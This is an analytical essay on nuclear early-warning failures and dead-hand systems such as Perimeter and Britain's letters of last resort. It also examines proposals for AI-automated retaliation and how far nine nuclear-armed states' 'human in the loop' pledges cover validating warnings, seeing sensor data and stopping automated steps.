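On 21 January 1968 a B-52 watching over Thule caught fire, and the crew had no time to inform SAC. Six of the seven men abandoned the aircraft and survived. It flew on over the base without a pilot and crashed on the sea ice about seven miles away. The conventional explosives in its four thermonuclear bombs detonated, but there was no nuclear explosion.

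Sagan argues that if the crash had caused a nuclear explosion at or near Thule, officers in the United States would have seen the same signs as after a successful Soviet attack. They had three sources of information about the base: direct radio contact, the bomb alarm and messages relayed by the B-52. The explosion would have turned the bomb alarm red and cut off both the radar station and the bomber. Officers would have been unlikely to suspect an accident, especially as the map of bomber routes approved by the president showed no flight near Thule.

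This danger depended on an accidental nuclear explosion. Engineers could not rule that out, because with the bomb design of the time, a detonation at one point in the conventional explosives might cause a nuclear yield. If the aircraft had hit the radar without a nuclear explosion, contact with both would still have been lost, but the bomb alarm should have stayed green or turned yellow. Officers would then have been in a situation closer to that of 1961, but without a bomber to ask.

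The flights that had helped SAC resolve one common-cause failure had thus created a possible second one. The bomber was useful as a separate source only while no single event could destroy both it and the radar, and its crash could have destroyed both. The Air Force ended its airborne alert flights after the accident.

### When a conventional strike looks nuclear

An enemy may also attack a warning system without planning a nuclear strike, because the satellites that warn of nuclear missiles also warn troops about conventional ones. This overlap between nuclear and conventional systems is called entanglement. In *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a study of surveillance technology in crises, Hersman, Younis and colleagues contrast it with the Cold War, when the United States kept most nuclear warning systems separate. American forces began using these systems more widely in conventional wars in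 the 1990s. Every NC3 asset mentioned in the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of American nuclear policy, had both uses, except those that control the nuclear delivery systems.

James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, developed the best-known argument about this danger in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). If China and the United States were fighting a conventional war, China might attack American warning satellites to help its conventional missiles get past American defences. The United States would also lose part of its nuclear warning, and could not easily tell which effect China wanted.

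Acton describes three ways in which this could lead to nuclear use. The United States might misread the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike, which he calls misinterpreted warning. It might also read China's intentions correctly but fear losing its ability to find Chinese nuclear forces or intercept their missiles. Its leaders would then feel pressure to act while they still had that ability, a period Acton calls the damage-limitation window. Finally, either side might fear a disarming first strike and consider firing its weapons before they were destroyed, which is known as crisis instability. Only the first depends on misjudging why the satellites were attacked, so better evidence about the attacker's intentions would not remove the other two.

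Separating the systems again would be difficult. Hersman and colleagues expect entanglement to grow in both directions, because hypersonic weapons and long-range cruise missiles are designed to evade traditional warning sensors. To detect them, the United States may have to use conventional surveillance systems for nuclear warning, including some that operate closer to an enemy and are easier to attack.

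### What governments have threatened

The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances, which could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks. Its examples included attacks on nuclear forces, their command and control, and "warning and attack assessment capabilities". The 2022 review kept a role for nuclear weapons in deterring a narrow range of non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects, but dropped the list of examples.

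Russia's 2020 policy on nuclear deterrence allowed for nuclear use in response to an attack on critical government or military sites whose loss would disrupt the response of its nuclear forces. This could cover warning radars, although the policy does not name them. The November 2024 revision kept this condition and widened others, for example by adding reliable information that aircraft, cruise missiles or drones had been launched on a massive scale and were crossing the Russian border. Neither government appears to have published a newer declaration on attacks against warning systems.

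These statements are meant to deter attacks on warning systems, and may do so. Through them, each government also tells its own officers to regard such an attack as exceptionally serious. But neither has committed itself to responding with nuclear weapons.

### Why recent strikes are a weak test

Recent experience supports some scepticism about the risks of entanglement. Ukraine attacked the Russian radar sites at Armavir and Orsk in 2024, and Iran damaged the American-built radar in Qatar in 2026. None of these attacks led to nuclear use. Russia's restraint after Armavir is the most useful evidence, because its 2020 policy arguably allowed a nuclear response to such an attack. Ukrainian drones also destroyed or damaged several of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025, again without a nuclear response. A government that threatens to answer such attacks with nuclear weapons evidently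 does not have to carry out the threat.

The cases provide much less evidence about the mistake that most concerns Acton. Ukraine and Iran have no nuclear weapons, so neither could have been clearing the way for its own nuclear strike. To make that mistake, Russian officers would have had to believe that the United States was using Ukraine's drones to prepare an American attack. The Russian radars also faced south, away from the route of American land-based missiles, and the war was an obvious conventional explanation for the damage.

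Even if the three strikes were a fair sample, they are too few to establish that the risk of escalation is low. If each strike had a 63 per cent chance of leading to nuclear use, there would still be a 5 per cent chance that none of the three did. The record therefore shows that escalation is not automatic, but not that it would be unlikely after an American strike on a Russian or Chinese radar.

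### The Soviet Perimeter system

A leader who fears being blinded or killed can arrange for retaliation to go ahead anyway. The Soviet Union developed a system for this purpose called Perimeter, often known as Dead Hand. By most accounts, it worked like this:

1. During a crisis, someone in authority switched the system on.
2. Sensors monitored radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
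3. If the sensors detected an explosion, the system checked whether it still had a communication link to the Soviet leadership.
4. If the link was dead, the system assumed that the leaders were dead too and passed launch authority to a small crew in a protected bunker.
5. If the crew went ahead, they launched command rockets, which would broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles as they flew over the country.

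*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), a study of automated nuclear threats, describes the steps from activation to the bunker. Other published accounts, based largely on interviews with former Soviet officers, describe the command rockets.

Sources disagree about how much the system could do without people. Schwartz and Horowitz call it semiautonomous, because an official in the bunker received the authority to launch. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes it as automated and largely irrevocable once triggered. The more detailed accounts include the bunker crew, so the semiautonomous version seems more likely, though Soviet engineers may also have considered a fully automatic one. It isn't clear how free the crew was to refuse.

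Officials and officers also disagree about whether Perimeter ever entered service. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), some former Soviet officials say that the Soviet Union studied and possibly developed the system but never deployed it. Other officers say that it went on duty in the mid-1980s, and the commander of Russia's missile forces told a Russian newspaper in 2011 that it was still on duty. Russia has published no technical description, so outsiders don't know which sensors it uses today or whether engineers have changed the conditions.

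If the reported conditions are right, Perimeter did not treat lost contact alone as enough evidence of an attack. A broken relay station like the one in Colorado would not have activated the bunker crew unless the sensors also detected a nuclear explosion. But a single nuclear explosion near Moscow, caused by an accident or an unauthorised launch, could have met both conditions by setting off the sensors and cutting the communication links. Sagan identified the same danger at Thule, except that in this case the Soviet leaders might really have been dead. The bunker crew would then have had to work out what had happened without orders, and perhaps without any other news.

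Supporters of Perimeter can argue that it made a false alarm less dangerous. A leader who trusts the system to retaliate after an attack has less reason to launch on an unconfirmed warning. This is a good argument if the leader believes the system will work and will not launch by mistake. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, but this argument, unlike deterrence, does not require the enemy to know about the system.

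Russia may also have more use for such a system than the United States. The introduction to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with two former American officials, claims that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command but the United States does not. This is plausibly because Russia relies more on land-based missiles and has had weaker satellite warning, so it has more to fear from a sudden attack on its leaders.

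### Britain's letters of last resort

Britain deals with the same problem by giving written instructions to its submarine commanders. A new prime minister handwrites four identical letters, one for each submarine that carries Britain's nuclear missiles. Each letter stays in a safe on board, and the commander is to open it only if a nuclear attack appears to have destroyed the British government and killed everyone authorised to give orders. The letter may reportedly tell the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use his own judgement or to place the submarine under an ally's command. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

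Before opening the letter, the commander is supposed to make several checks. The historian Peter Hennessy reported that one of them is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The government has not published the full list or said how long the silence must last.

Radio 4 is a sensible second source because the BBC does not depend on the navy's transmitters. The two are not fully independent, since a long national power failure could affect both, and a fault in the submarine's own receiver might make both seem silent. But a submarine that nobody can find has plenty of time to wait, and silence becomes much stronger evidence of disaster as it continues. Suppose accidental outages last six hours on average and follow the exponential pattern described earlier. Almost 99 per cent of them would still be continuing after four minutes, about as long as SAC was cut off in 1961, but only about one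 in 160,000 would last more than three days.

The prime minister's letters are fail-deadly only if they order retaliation. If they forbid it, losing contact makes a launch less likely than it would be under a living prime minister who might order one. The enemy doesn't know which order the letters contain.

### The case for an American dead hand

In August 2019 the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (War on the Rocks) that new weapons were shortening the time between an attack's detection and its arrival. As Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the concern, hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones could leave leaders too little time to respond before an attack crippled NC3. An enemy who expected such an attack to succeed might be tempted to strike first.

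Lowther and McGiffin proposed an "automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". It would detect an attack, choose a response and direct the nuclear forces. Leaders would decide on the possible responses beforehand, when they had time to think, and the enemy would know that killing the president or destroying the command posts could not prevent retaliation.

The proposal is most persuasive about the weakness of the existing system, in which the president may have only a few minutes to decide and could die before giving an order. But its designers must choose when the program would launch. If it launches before warheads explode, it must rely on the same satellite and radar evidence that has produced false alarms, without the delay that has given officers time to recognise them. If it waits for explosions, the country must absorb the attack before responding, and submarines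 with reliable orders could then provide much of the retaliation without an automatic decision.

Schwartz and Horowitz list several other objections. Automated systems fail in unexpected ways, as when flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes of Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. They can also act too quickly for anyone to correct them, and nobody could reverse a nuclear strike. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading helped to wipe about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes, though the market recovered.

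A program's output can also reflect the fears of the people who run it. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials fed it selective information that tended to confirm their view that the United States was aggressive, and this bias contributed to the Able Archer war scare of 1983. Lowther and McGiffin's plan to settle responses in advance would not prevent this kind of mistake, because the bias would affect the program's assessment of whether an attack was happening.

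Hackers might also try to trigger the system or stop it from responding. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) in which military officers, officials and academics played out a crisis. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups that could exploit a cyber weakness in the enemy's NC3 launched a nuclear attack. A weakness in a dead hand could therefore encourage the first strike the system is meant to prevent.

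An override would help only if someone used it in time. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of an automated American missile-defence system that shot down a British aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both crew members. The operators had one minute to override the system, but they trusted it. The United States has since promised to keep a human in the loop for decisions to use nuclear weapons, so fully automating those decisions would contradict its stated policy.

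### Whether automated threats are more convincing

Schwartz and Horowitz also tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable. Their theory comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers drive towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Similarly, a leader who hands a launch decision to a computer may convince an enemy that he cannot back down. In a simple model, an enemy that would gain *b* by defying the threat and lose *c* in a nuclear strike should give in when the probability of a strike is greater than *b*/*c*. Automation strengthens the threat if it raises the enemy's estimate of that probability.

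The researchers asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. Everyone first read a version in which President Putin warned NATO against using missiles or strike aircraft but did not mention nuclear weapons. They then read two versions in which he explicitly threatened a nuclear strike. He kept the final decision in one, while in the other AI would launch a weapon automatically if Russian warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft.

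In the first experiment, 800 members of the public read an explicit threat, half the automated one and half the human one. Those who read the automated threat put the probability of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read the human one. Twenty per cent of them strongly opposed defying Russia, compared with 10.9 per cent of the other group. But they also put the risk of accidental nuclear use more than 13 points higher. A second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. The automated threat was still more credible, but its effect on willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

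The third experiment used 117 members of the British parliament, who read both explicit threats in random order.

| Members of parliament | Threat without mention of nuclear weapons | Putin decides | AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO defied Russia | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to defying Russia, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

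Automation made almost no difference to how likely the members thought nuclear use was. It did make them slightly less willing to defy Russia, a statistically significant effect. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less certain of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Since politicians have more influence over such decisions than the public, the evidence that automation makes threats more effective is fairly weak. Schwartz and Horowitz say their findings do not mean states should adopt automation.

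The experiments also tested a different kind of system from Perimeter or the one Lowther and McGiffin proposed. The imaginary Russian system was meant to protect an invasion, and it would have responded to conventional weapons while Putin was alive and in command. Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, which a real government might struggle to prove. The threat included no information about how often the Russian warning systems raised false alarms, although any false alarm could have launched the weapon.

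## What "human in the loop" requires, and which states have promised it

A government that let a computer launch nuclear weapons, like the imaginary Russia in these experiments, would probably be breaking a promise. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control the use of these weapons. This is usually called keeping a "human in the loop". Hill and Gerras (2024), writing for the US Army War College, say that American leaders used the phrase during the Cold War to calm public fears about nuclear weapons.

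In 2012 the US Department of Defense gave the phrase a technical meaning for autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026), an index of national commitments, a human is in the loop if the weapon cannot engage a target until an operator has selected and authorised it. This definition concerns the last step before a weapon fires. A nuclear warning passes through many earlier steps, so the phrase could mean any of four things:

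1. A person authorises the launch.
2. A person validates the warning, by judging whether the alarm is real before it goes further.
3. A person can see the underlying sensor data as well as the software's verdict.
4. A person can stop an automated step before it takes effect.

Requiring a person to authorise a launch is a different safeguard from allowing a person to stop one. If that person is dead or out of contact, a launch that needs authorisation does not happen, but a launch that a machine has already begun goes ahead because nobody stops it.

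A person validating an alarm must have the authority to reject it, as Petrov did in 1983 when he could report the alarm as false. An operator whose procedure offers only "accept" lacks that authority, and one who sees only a program's conclusion has little basis for disagreeing. It also matters who the person is. By most accounts, a small bunker crew could authorise a launch under the Soviet Perimeter system, which would satisfy the requirement for human authority without involving any political leader.

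### A launch that keeps the promise

Suppose a country feeds all its satellite and radar data into one program, which gives every alarm a score out of 10. At 8 or above, the program declares an attack, connects the president to an emergency conference and orders the bombers into the air, all without needing anyone's approval. Nobody can halt these steps. Officers at the conference see the score but not the readings behind it. The program is not connected to the missiles, which only the president can order to be launched.

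One night, sunlight on high clouds sets off the satellite alarm while the main radar is under repair. The program gives the satellite score of 9 all the weight, as in the earlier reweighting example, and declares an attack. The president asks whether radar confirms the attack, but no one at the conference can find out, and with two minutes left the president orders a launch.

A human authorised that launch, so the government has kept its promise in the narrowest sense. But no officer judged whether the alarm was real, and no one could see that the radar had supplied nothing or keep the bombers on the ground. With the peacetime figures used earlier, the probability of an attack was about 0.1 per cent.

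An officer with the authority to validate the alarm could have held it back while someone checked on the radar. Access to the separate readings would have answered the president's question. A way to stop the bombers would also have helped, because the other side might detect them taking off and raise its own readiness, which could then look like confirmation of the attack.

### American, British and French wording

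In 2021, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended AI for early warning and, in the same report, asked nuclear-armed states to affirm that only humans can authorise nuclear use. Chris McGuire, then at the White House, told ChinaTalk that he suggested a similar statement that year and that Pentagon officials found the idea odd. He thinks the statement got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review almost because they had more important things to argue about.

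In October 2022 the Biden administration published a promise to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. This went further than the commission had requested. The United States, Britain and France had made nearly the same promise two months earlier, in a joint paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty recognises those three countries, Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states.

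The promise covers actions critical to "informing" the president's decision. A missile warning does inform that decision, so the promise seems to require a person somewhere between the sensors and the president. How much it requires depends on which actions count as "critical", and none of the three governments appears to have published a list. American software already deletes duplicate satellite reports without anyone's approval, which few people would call critical. A filter that discards false tracks is harder to classify, because its work is usually routine but it could discard the track of a real missile.

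McGuire thinks the promise allows AI in warning and requires only that the decision to use the weapons stay with the president. He told ChinaTalk that "no AI in NC3" is a "profoundly wrong" summary of the policy, and that AI will greatly help early warning. In March 2026 the head of Strategic Command told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped it to interpret vast streams of data. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes this testimony as a sign of how fast the technology is entering nuclear operations, though the testimony does not show that AI helps to judge missile warnings.

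The Trump administration repeated the American promise in its May 2026 national report to that year's NPT conference, but shortened it. It promised a human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions, but dropped the earlier requirement of a human for all critical actions. The new version, read literally, requires only one person anywhere in the warning chain. The omission may be only editorial, since the administration had joined Britain and France in repeating the older wording in October 2025.

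Congress adopted a narrower version in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which made it American policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. This principle applies after the president has decided, so officers in the imaginary launch above could have complied fully by passing on the order by hand. The Arms Control Association's index, last reviewed in July 2026, lists no later amendment to section 1638 and no successor to the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

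Britain also made its own promise, in its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022, to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever use it made of AI. The word "political" makes this more specific than most pledges about who the human must be. The letters of last resort seem compatible with the promise because a prime minister writes them, but control is only loosely "political" if a letter leaves the choice to the submarine commander.

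France cited the 2022 joint commitment in its report to the 2026 NPT conference. All three governments also endorsed the Blueprint for Action, which came out of a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea and uses almost the same words. According to Kimball, the 2023 draft of an American-led declaration on military AI contained the pledge on nuclear weapons, but the current version does not.

### China and Russia

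On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, told ChinaTalk that the United States had pursued such a statement for a couple of years, but he would not call the result an agreement. Each government put the same sentence in its own account of the meeting. It is much simpler than the American pledge of 2022 and does not mention informing the decision, so it does not commit China to having a person check a warning.

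China went a little further in a November 2025 white paper on arms control. It said that humans must take "ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapons systems should be under human control to prevent unauthorised actions. This could cover automated steps as well as the launch decision, but the aim is to prevent unauthorised actions, and a false warning can lead to an authorised launch.

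Russia prefers to make its own statements about human control and avoid shared definitions. In comments to the United Nations in December 2024, it said that human control is an important constraint on weapons that use AI and that the human decision-maker is responsible for the use of force. But it opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. In its report to the 2026 NPT conference, Russia said that human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the country's highest leaders.

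That wording could cover early warning, but it is too vague to show whether it does. It would also be hard to use against Perimeter. If a human crew still has to act before the command rockets fly, Russia could say that human judgement remains decisive, even after the leaders meant to oversee the system have died.

### India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

India has endorsed human control over nuclear weapons several times. In February 2026 its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that decisions about nuclear weapons would remain under human control. On 19 October the Indian member of parliament Manish Tewari told a UN committee that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). As reported, neither statement covers how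 warnings are checked.

Pakistan has said that it supports "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. This statement supports a principle but does not describe Pakistan's own practice. Pakistan also endorsed the 2024 Blueprint for Action, which has broader wording about informing decisions.

Israel and North Korea do not appear in the Arms Control Association's index, and neither seems to have made a comparable promise. Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so a statement about how it controls them would be awkward. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces instead provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers its command system. The law does not specify whether "automatically" means by machine or under orders given in advance.

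### The General Assembly vote

Mexico tried to turn these separate statements into a common demand by proposing what became UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution demands that humans keep "control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this into practice and to affirm that such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asks them to report voluntarily to international forums on how they carry out those policies.

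This covers more than the launch decision, at least if NC3 includes warning sensors, as it does in American usage. But the resolution does not define control or oversight. According to a machine transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Mexico told delegates that the text created no new mechanism or process and had no effect on the budget. The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, which supported the resolution, pointed out in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4* that the wording would not necessarily keep AI out of nuclear command systems.

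The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Bjertén and Varella, 2025, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). China, India and Pakistan, which also have nuclear weapons, abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. So none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution, although seven had endorsed or would soon repeat some version of its main idea.

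In its *Explanation of vote* (2025), given also on behalf of Britain and the United States, France objected that the text did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. The three governments then repeated their commitment to human control, so their stated objection was to the resolution's balance, not its central demand. The United States may have had a wider motive, because it warned of a "global governance regime" for AI when it voted against a companion resolution on military AI, as Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

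India explained its abstention in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Its delegate said that humans would make decisions to use nuclear weapons, but that the subject needed more discussion because states did not share an understanding of the concepts. He added that AI might improve nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, also abstained and spoke of balancing risks and opportunities.

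Other governments' reasons are harder to establish. Russia dislikes undefined terms, which could explain a vote against "control and oversight". China abstained even though the resolution takes note of its joint statement with the United States. In the committee's debates, delegates from Pakistan, North Korea and Israel explained their votes on other drafts.

Some supporters also had doubts. Egypt regretted that negotiators had made the draft much less ambitious and that the nuclear-weapon states still did not support it. Switzerland thought the text neglected what is specific about human control of nuclear weapons and could have given more attention to how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. It abstained on one paragraph partly because the wording might imply that AI errors could directly cause a nuclear incident. If a person has to authorise every launch, an AI error can cause one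 only by misleading that person, which a false warning could do.

The 2026 NPT conference ended without an agreed outcome, as the previous two had, so the American, Russian and French reports remain separate national statements. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the UN treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. Their warning about AI mentioned early-warning systems, which most of the national pledges do not mention. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

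### The promises against the four requirements

| Text | A person authorises launch | A person validates the warning | A person can see the sensor data | A person can stop an automated step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British AI strategy, June 2022 | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| US-British-French paper, August 2022 | Yes | Probably, through "informing" | Not mentioned | If the step is "critical" |
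| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Yes | Probably, through "informing" | Not mentioned | If the step is "critical" |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | Yes, in carrying out the decision | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Perhaps, through "human control" |
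| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Yes | Perhaps, through "oversight" | Not mentioned | Perhaps, through "control" |
| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | Yes | Probably, through "informing" | Not mentioned | Unclear |
| Russian report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | Probably | Unclear | Not mentioned | Unclear |
| Indian statement, October 2026 | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

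None of these pledges covers whether anyone will see the readings behind a program's verdict, so a government could show an officer only a fused score without breaking its word. A government could still provide this access without promising it. In its 2026 request for threat-warning software, for example, the Pentagon requires bidders to show where the data behind each output came from.

Governments also disagree about what the texts they signed mean. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), finds little clarity about national positions or the definitions of "human in the loop", "human on the loop" and "human control". As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on putting the principle into practice.

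### Whether a promise about launch is worth having

Supporters of a simple promise value it mainly because rivals can agree on it. An analysis for the John Quincy Adams Society (2025), a network that favours restraint in American foreign policy, calls human control a "modest but significant entry point" for wider arms control talks with China. In their interview with War on the Rocks, Scharre and Depp call China's statement a "valuable first step". McGuire, speaking from experience, makes the similar point that China is rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy.

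The record gives this argument some support. China accepted a sentence about the launch decision but abstained on a resolution about the whole command system. India similarly accepted human decisions on use but questioned the broader concepts. There are exceptions. The United States, Britain and France opposed the resolution while keeping a broad pledge of their own, and Pakistan endorsed similar wording at the summit in South Korea. Those documents leave each government to decide what the wording requires.

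Critics reply that a promise to keep humans in control of launch protects the part of the process that is least likely to change. Presidents have little reason to give up their authority, but commanders have strong reasons to automate the slow work of collecting and interpreting data. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, calls the principle necessary but "clearly insufficient". He describes a president with little time to act, choosing from a list of counterstrikes that an algorithm has selected. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, questioned how reassuring it is for a human to make the final decision in such conditions.

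How much this objection matters depends partly on how well people judge machine warnings, which no pledge can guarantee, and partly on what the alternative is. A narrow promise does no harm if governments treat it as a start, but it may do harm if they offer it as proof that they have dealt with the danger. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

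Kimball proposes keeping AI that assists early warning physically disconnected from launch authority. This would make it harder for software to bypass the president, but it would not have prevented the imaginary launch above, in which the program had no connection to the missiles. His proposal to keep AI out of target selection covers advice given after an attack. To protect the warning as well, governments would have to make promises about validation and access to data.

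### Whether anyone could check

Any of these promises would be hard to verify. Kimball argues that the nuclear powers could freeze their numbers of missile launchers and bombers because they could check each other's remotely. But satellite images can't show whether an officer or a program assesses a missile warning. Inspectors inside a command post might find out, but they would also learn how an enemy could disable it, and engineers could change the software after the inspection. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that a government would have to understand how the other side's military is adopting AI, which is a well-kept secret.

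Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that every nuclear power would keep a promise to leave a human in the loop. They cite the Soviet dead hand as a precedent and suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind. Such states have the most to fear from a sudden attack on their leaders, so their promises may be the least reliable.

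One reply is that a promise can be useful without verification. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) recognises that international limits on AI are hard to verify, and recommends that states manage the risks through limits they impose on themselves. A state that adopts such a limit for its own safety can benefit from it without foreign inspection. Its officials can cite the limit when they reject a contractor's design, and its legislature can ask whether the military has complied.

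Cheating on a launch promise also brings limited benefits. An automated threat can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, and a government that announced one would reveal that it had broken its promise. A secret system like Perimeter is a partial exception, since it can still reassure its own side's leaders. The argument is weaker for a promise about warning, because a military that secretly let software validate alarms would gain time in a crisis whether or not the enemy knew.

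Regular reporting could narrow the gap a little. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to report to a standing group of government experts on the AI tools they use in nuclear command and on their safeguards. A government could state which steps need a person's approval and whether officers see each sensor's readings separately, without revealing the software or the alarm thresholds. Other states could not confirm the answers, but they could compare them with procurement documents, official testimony and later reports, and ask about any differences. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) describes resolution 80/23 as a platform for continuing that kind of discussion, despite the votes against it.

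## How well people judge machine warnings

Even if a government published every step that needs a person's approval, outsiders would not know how well those people judge alarms. Advisers to the Nuclear Threat Initiative feared that a human in the loop may be necessary but not sufficient, because AI and other new technologies can make the information people rely on less reliable. This concern led to a study for which the organization interviewed 32 experts (NTI, 2025).

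An officer's verdict, like a sensor reading, is evidence of an attack, so it has a likelihood ratio. If an officer accepts 90 per cent of true warnings and 1 per cent of false ones, the ratio for "accept" is 90. In the earlier peacetime example, that officer's agreement would raise the probability of an attack after a satellite alarm from 0.1 to about 8 per cent. If the officer instead accepted 99 per cent of true warnings but half of the false ones, agreement would raise it only to about 0.2 per cent.

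### The argument from Petrov

People who trust human judgement usually start with Stanislav Petrov, who decided in September 1983 that a Soviet satellite alarm was false. An article in Small Wars Journal replaces him with a fast AI system that receives the same false report. Nazir and Imtiaz argue more broadly in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that military AI in all nine nuclear-armed states is becoming faster and more opaque, and is removing the room for human judgement that prevented a war. The public evidence can't support a claim about all nine, because almost nothing is known about AI in the warning systems of several of them.

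In *Survival* (2026), the journal of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, Nathan Orlando discusses the crucial role of human judgement in averting nuclear use. The case for letting officers depart from procedure is that engineers write procedures for the faults they foresee, and a serious false alarm often comes from one they didn't. Officers who only follow the procedure will repeat the engineers' mistake. Judgement lets them use knowledge from outside the warning system, as Petrov did when he reasoned that the United States would not start a war with five missiles. His reasoning was independent of the alarm because sunlight on clouds could cause a false satellite detection but could not change what he knew about American strategy.

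How far Petrov departed from procedure is uncertain. According to Small Wars Journal, he told his superiors nothing, but most accounts say he reported the alarm as false. The difference matters because reporting a false alarm is part of validating a warning, while concealing one takes the decision away from everyone else. i24NEWS's *The Soviet officer who disobeyed orders and prevented nuclear war* says people still debate how decisive he was, since he could not have ordered a strike himself. His superiors might have reached the same conclusion without him.

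According to Intel Today's *On This Day — Stanislav Petrov Saves the World from Nuclear War* (2025), Petrov was standing in for a sick colleague, and probably all his colleagues would have followed the procedure. He told the BBC that the others were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders. If that is right, the safeguard in 1983 was one unusual man who was on duty by chance. This point, which his admirers make themselves, weakens their case for relying on human judgement, because a government that does so has to rely on whoever is on shift.

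People recognised all seven of the alarms described earlier as false, which is better evidence than a single case but still a small sample. Staff who wrongly accepted one false alarm in three would have about a 6 per cent chance of rejecting seven in a row. The sample is also biased, because a false alarm that led to a nuclear war might have left few people to study it. Although nobody launched nuclear weapons in these cases, the alarms in 1979 and 1980 had already set aircraft in motion before staff dismissed them.

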